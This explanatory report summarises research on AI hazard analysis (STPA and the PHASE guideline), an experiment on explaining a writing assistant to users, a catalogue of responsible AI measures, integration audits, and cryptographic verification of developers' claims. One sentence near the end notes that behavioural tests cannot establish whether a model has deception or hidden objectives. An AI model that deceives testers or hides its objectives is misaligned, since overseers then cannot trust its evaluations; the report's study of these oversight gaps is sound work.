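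Rismani and colleagues included loss scenarios that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which a system gains capabilities that its safeguards do not cover. For example, a company might tune its image filter to catch violent pictures, then update the model so that it can also draw convincing official documents. The filter would still catch violent pictures, but it would have no rule against forged passports. Analysts therefore need to repeat the analysis when a system is retrained, updated or put to a new use.

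The insulin case shows that analysts shouldn't rely on the list of losses alone. The analysts included the patient's quality of life and autonomy, but the 17 unsafe control actions they found in the pump's operation all concerned too much or too little insulin, and they identified none that related directly to social or ethical risks. In their diagram, the patient has no direct way to send information to the pump or the algorithm, though someone about to go for a long run might well want to do so. An analyst who took autonomy seriously could have started with that missing connection.

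Because different analysts may produce different results, Rismani and colleagues suggest that several people do the analysis and compare their lists. They piloted the guideline with graduate students but did not test whether teams using PHASE find more real hazards than teams using another method. The guideline also stops before the analyst turns loss scenarios into safety requirements, the step engineers most need. Mylius (2025) found in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA could identify causes of harm from the most advanced AI systems that less structured methods may miss.

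### Does explaining a system make people safer?

In a common PHASE loss scenario, a user has the wrong idea of how a system works. For example, a doctor who misunderstands an alarm might order the wrong test. The obvious remedy is to explain the system better, and the lab tested a version of this with a writing assistant.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a job cover letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant generated and filtered its suggestions. Both videos were accurate, so the experiment compared people with a less and a more complete understanding of the assistant. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions to see who would catch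 the errors.

The researchers expected people given the fuller explanation to write better letters. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions this group accepted contained errors, compared with 22% for the other group. But in the main experiment, those who had learned how the assistant worked wrote letters with more grammatical errors, even though they understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. They also tended to accept a higher proportion of flawed suggestions.

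Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. People who saw the longer video learned that the assistant filtered its suggestions, which could have sounded like a quality check. Another possible explanation is that only 42% of them were native English speakers, compared with about 67% of those who saw the short video. This difference was not statistically significant, but in a group of 24 it could still have affected how many grammatical errors people noticed.

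The experiment also used an old model, GPT-3.5, with deliberate mistakes. Current assistants seldom misspell words, and a writer might treat an invented qualification differently from a grammatical slip. Still, a team that writes "train the users" as its safety requirement should check whether trained users catch more errors. Briefly explaining where the system fails may help users more than explaining at length how it works.

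### Getting companies to act

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022 about what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The practitioners liked having a structure for work they often did by brainstorming, and many liked that STPA starts from what people stand to lose. FMEA was more familiar, but some worried that it would overlook the setting in which people use a product.

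The participants were giving first impressions after about five minutes of introduction to each method. Most were researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. All the participants already worked on ethical risks, so they were probably more sympathetic to the methods than the product teams who would have to supply the information and make the changes.

The practitioners' main doubts were about their employers. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and an ethics review can delay a launch. In some companies the review is optional, and the reviewers can't always make anyone act on the results. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use these methods.

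According to Rismani and colleagues, Martelaro and his co-authors had already interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. PHASE partly addresses this objection. An analyst can't divide a large model into neat functions, but can still map the people, data and filters around it. General-purpose models remain difficult because nobody can list all their uses. With PHASE, analysts examine one use at a time, such as making and publishing a storyboard, so every other use needs a separate analysis.

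Hazard analysis also assumes that the product should be built. It might make software that guesses people's gender from their faces slightly safer, but it can't determine whether such software should exist. A team needs to debate that question before it starts drawing control diagrams.

People may not act on a hazard analysis, even a thorough one. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll (2026) argues that before past technological disasters, people knew about the hazards but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) One remedy Kroll proposes is to make it possible to trace who is responsible for each requirement. PHASE can help because its diagrams show who controls what. In the image-generator case, a manager could see from the diagram that the ethics staff were supposed to set the filtering requirements, and from the loss scenarios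 that they had too many reviews to do it on time. The manager would then have to hire more staff or delay the launch.

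## Measuring and auditing an AI system

A hazard analysis gives a team a list of dangerous states. To know whether its product has entered one, the team has to measure something and decide what result would be bad enough to act on. Researchers have published hundreds of measures of fairness, privacy and other AI ethics principles, but they seldom say what result would be unacceptable.

### From a component to a harm

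A responsible AI measure is a defined way to assess how far an AI system meets an ethics principle. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) place measures in a chain from a part of the system to the people it could hurt. The table applies this chain to bank software that approves or refuses loans.

| Link | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The part of the system under examination | The output, meaning approvals and refusals |
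| Attribute | An observable property of that part | The distribution of approvals between two groups |
| Measure | A way to put a number on the attribute | Disparate impact: the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's |
| Criterion | The standard for judging the number | The ratio must be at least 0.8 |
| Hazard | A state that could lead to harm | One group systematically gets fewer loans |
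| Harm | What people suffer | A family can't buy a home |

The bank would do well to fill in the table from the bottom. Rismani and colleagues note that people often choose what to measure based on convenience, precedent and the available tools. If the bank starts with a number its software already reports, it may struggle to explain whom measuring it is meant to protect.

Suppose that 500 people from group A apply and the bank approves 300, or 60%. From group B, 200 people apply and the bank approves 90, or 45%. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.75, so the bank fails the criterion. With this many applicants, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. In a branch with 20 applicants from each group, the same rates would mean 12 approvals against 9, and that difference might be chance. The ratio doesn't identify the cause of the gap, which could be biased lending records, a stand-in for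 group membership such as postcode, or a real difference in income. The bank would have to examine its data and model to find out.

Whether 0.75 is a failure also depends on the bank's threshold. The system would pass with a threshold of 0.7, but if the bank required equal approval rates, the system would fail by 15 percentage points. The figure of 0.8 is a rule of thumb from American guidance on hiring, and nobody has shown that it suits lending. It can also hide a large difference in refusals. If the bank approved 95% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio would be 0.84, which passes, but members of group B would be four times as likely to be refused. A bank that adopts 0.8 should therefore be able to explain to the people in the group with the lower approval rate why the remaining gap is tolerable.

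Even a well-justified threshold can miss some harms. The bank could reach 0.8 by approving six more people from group B, but if those six couldn't repay, the ratio would improve while they fell into debt. The bank could instead compare how often it refuses creditworthy people in each group, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Neither measure captures the harm to people who didn't apply because they expected a refusal, or to those who got a loan at a very high interest rate.

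### What the published measures cover

Rismani and colleagues reviewed 257 computing papers and extracted 791 measures covering 11 ethics principles. Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles, which include dignity, responsibility and sustainability, together make up about a tenth.

The measures also cluster around two components, with 57.3% assessing the model and 42.6% its output (a measure can count under both). Only about 3% assess the full system. One likely reason is that researchers can test a model with public data but need access to the organisation that uses a full system to study it. Sustainability is the exception, with fifteen measures that assess the full system, for example by adding up energy consumption.

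Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion, and some criteria were too vague to apply, such as the advice that good explanations should be "stable". The researchers found no measure of technology-facilitated violence, such as stalking through an app. They also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced, so although lowering a bias score may well help someone, there is no evidence in this literature that it does.

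Asking users directly brings the measurement closer to their experience, and 17.3% of the measures record people's perceptions. These measures can also mislead. In the lab's experiment with a writing assistant, people who found the assistant easier to use wrote letters with more errors.

The review excluded papers on embodied systems, such as autonomous vehicles, so the lab has no equivalent catalogue for robots. The database search ended in August 2023, before much of the research on today's chatbots and agents was published. Assigning a hazard and a harm to each measure took judgement, and the lead author handled most of the entries. Two of the five authors worked at Google Research, and Google funded the project.

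### Using the dataset

The team has published its measures as a spreadsheet in the online repository figshare, with an interactive chart. Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, explain its 16 columns, which include the principle, the component, the type of harm and a link to the original paper. (They give slightly different shares from the review, such as 45.0% for fairness.) A practitioner could use it like this:

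1. Filter the measures by principle and component, or by the type of harm to prevent.
2. Compare how each remaining measure works, what criterion it uses and what kind of system its inventors tried it on.
3. Read the original paper for the most promising ones, because the spreadsheet only summarises it.
4. Set a criterion for the product, and write down the reason for it.

For example, a hospital that wants to share patient records for research could filter the measures for privacy and input data. One result would be the K-value, the size of the smallest group of people whose records look alike. With a K-value of 5, every patient shares an age band, sex and district with at least four others, so nobody can single out one record from those details. But if everyone in a group has the same disease, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in that group learns the diagnosis. The hospital would need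 a second measure to show how much the diagnoses vary within each group.

The dataset is therefore better for finding candidate measures than for choosing between them. The interactive chart covers only principle, component and primary harm, so users have to open the spreadsheet to filter by application area. The team plans to let other researchers add measures, which will be necessary for the dataset to stay useful.

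### Auditing how the parts work together

A hospital could choose good measures for its AI system's data and model and still have a dangerous system, because the fault may lie in the connection between them. A system integration audit examines how the parts of a system work with each other, with their surroundings or with other systems. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for such audits of AI and kept 58. They sorted the audits by where integration takes place and gave a hospital example for each category.

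*Between components*, an auditor might check whether the link that sends patients' records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that affect the model's results. A database that stores weight in pounds and a model that takes kilograms can each pass their own tests but produce a wrong dose together.

An auditor might study the interaction *between a system and its surroundings*, such as how physicians use the model's recommendations when deciding which patients to treat first. An accurate recommendation is of little use if it arrives after the physician has decided.

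An audit between systems might assess how a commercial language model's summaries of patient records affect another model that uses them to predict clinical risk. If a summary leaves out a previous heart attack, the second model will calculate the risk as if the patient had never had one. Davis and colleagues found that auditors usually examine the two systems separately. The supplier and the hospital rarely work together to trace a fault from one system to the other.

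Davis and colleagues also identified four functions that the audits serve. The hospital examples in this table are invented.

| Function | Purpose | Typical result | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk exploration | To find where faults might arise | A set of questions | Ask nurses when they would miss an alert |
| Risk determination | To establish whether a suspected risk is real and how serious it is | A measurement or a pass/fail decision | Send 1,000 test records through the link and count the errors |
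| Coordination | To divide the work and share information | A list of tasks | Agree who at the supplier will provide the logs |
| Procedural regularity | To make the audit consistent and repeatable | A report or certificate | Record each step so that another team can repeat it |

The documents assess 33 qualities. The most common is technical performance, which 69.0% of the documents assess. Three qualities are specific to integration. *Compatibility* (10.3%) means that connected parts work together, for instance because they run matching software versions. *Completeness* (8.6%) means that a process has all the parts it needs. A model that uses country of origin to predict heart disease is incomplete if the hospital's records allow for only a few countries. *Oversight* (6.9%) means that it is clear who has the authority to make a decision, such as overruling a risk score, and that they can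 use that authority.

Davis and colleagues report that 65.5% of the documents propose or conceptualise a method instead of applying an existing one, so they offer little to a reader looking for a tested procedure. Only 44.8% use the word "auditor", often without saying what qualifies someone to be one or whether they work for the company being audited. Some audits also examine only the model instead of the whole system. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, set out to audit systems that classify melanoma but measured only the performance of the models. Robots appear in four of the 58 documents (6.9%). The search, run in November 2024, relied on academic databases, so it probably missed audits that companies carry out but do not publish.

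### How far the comparison with aviation goes

Davis and colleagues compare these audits with those in aviation, where integration audits date from the 1960s and are mandatory for all aircraft. They identify three conditions for such audits: an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests of the whole system for system-level faults. The AI audits met the third condition because the researchers selected them for it. Most had no independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard.

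Regulators in an international audit programme get full access to medical device makers' systems, even though those companies have trade secrets. AI companies often use trade secrets as an excuse to refuse access.

Aviation audits can also fail to prevent disasters. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had updated and deployed the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter its errors. Davis and colleagues see the crashes as a warning to the AI industry, which has far weaker safeguards. But the aircraft had passed through the same regulatory regime that they present as a model, and the American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The AI industry could repeat this failure if it copied the paperwork without ensuring that auditors were independent.

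Unlike an airline, which knows which version of an aircraft it has bought, a hospital that rents a language model may also find that the supplier has altered or withdrawn it. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts. Belo's only recourse was an online form, and an audit from the month before would have been of little use.

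Another difference is that a plane crash is obvious and investigators look for its cause, whereas a person whom a bank wrongly refuses a loan may never find out that software was involved. The AI industry therefore can't count on accidents to expose the faults that its audits miss. It would have to look for them, for instance by following up a sample of refused applicants.

### When verification misleads

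Auditors without access to a system have to rely on what its developers publish about it. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims by 12 developers and could directly verify only 21% from the accompanying information. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims in evaluation reports and model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. Only 38.1% of all the claims were well supported, and only 26.3% of those about safety.

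A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A bank could use one to prove that its approval ratio on a set of applications was above 0.8 while keeping the applications and its model secret. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents these proofs as a way to reconcile laws that require companies to submit to checks with the companies' need to protect confidential data and models.

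The method has also become more practical. A full proof can take hundreds of seconds for each query to a model with billions of parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full proof with a check based on sampling, which cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds. The check caught the forms of cheating the researchers tried. A customer who pays for a large model could use such a check to catch a supplier who secretly answers with a cheaper one.

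In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) object to the assumptions behind these methods. Before a computer can check a claim, somebody has to turn a messy question of governance into a computation. They argue that existing approaches involve systematic fallacies at this step, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead the public to trust a process that doesn't deserve it.

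Suppose the bank proves that its ratio was 0.82 on 1,000 past applications. The proof is valid, but the bank chose the applications and could have tuned its model to do well on them. Its loan officers could also be overruling the software whenever it approves someone from group B. A regulator therefore can't conclude from the proof alone that the bank lends fairly.

Verification could fix part of this if the regulator made the bank commit to one model, then chose the applications itself and required a proof for every later decision. This would stop the bank from tuning its model to the test or swapping it afterwards. It would do nothing about the loan officers, and it couldn't settle whether 0.8 was the right threshold. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early case for verifiable claims, acknowledges that they are only part of trustworthy development and that laws and their enforcement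 matter greatly.

The critique is more convincing as a warning about how people will interpret proofs than as a reason to do without them. A check that catches a swapped model prevents one easy way to cheat. Paris and colleagues, who do not reject verification, want researchers from several disciplines to develop technical and non-technical processes together. For the bank, that could mean combining the proof with interviews of refused applicants and an inspector's right to see how staff use the software.

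Tests of a model's behaviour invite similar overconfidence. *Position* (2026) argues that new rules, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53, presume evidence about properties such as deception and hidden objectives. Behavioural tests record what a model does during testing and were not designed to establish what is going on inside it.

### What does "open" mean?

Some claims are hard to check because people disagree about what they mean. Developers often describe a model as "open", which suggests that outsiders can inspect it and build on it, but many such models come with restrictions on their use, or without the training code or data. Critics call this "open-washing", but it is difficult to prove that a company has broken a promise.

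In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) examined what openness means in other fields. They used software to sort 224,123 article abstracts into topics, picked out 98 concepts, such as open surgery and open science, and analysed their definitions. The concepts fell under three themes: interaction between inside and outside, freedom, and inclusiveness. They also distinguished the properties of an open thing from the actions it allows and the benefits expected from it.

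A vague claim, such as that an AI model is open, is easier to check when it is broken into parts. If a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, anyone can confirm that they can be downloaded. The licence determines whether a hospital may adapt the model for patient care. The hospital also needs the staff and computers to do so, a point that participants raised in the workshop behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).
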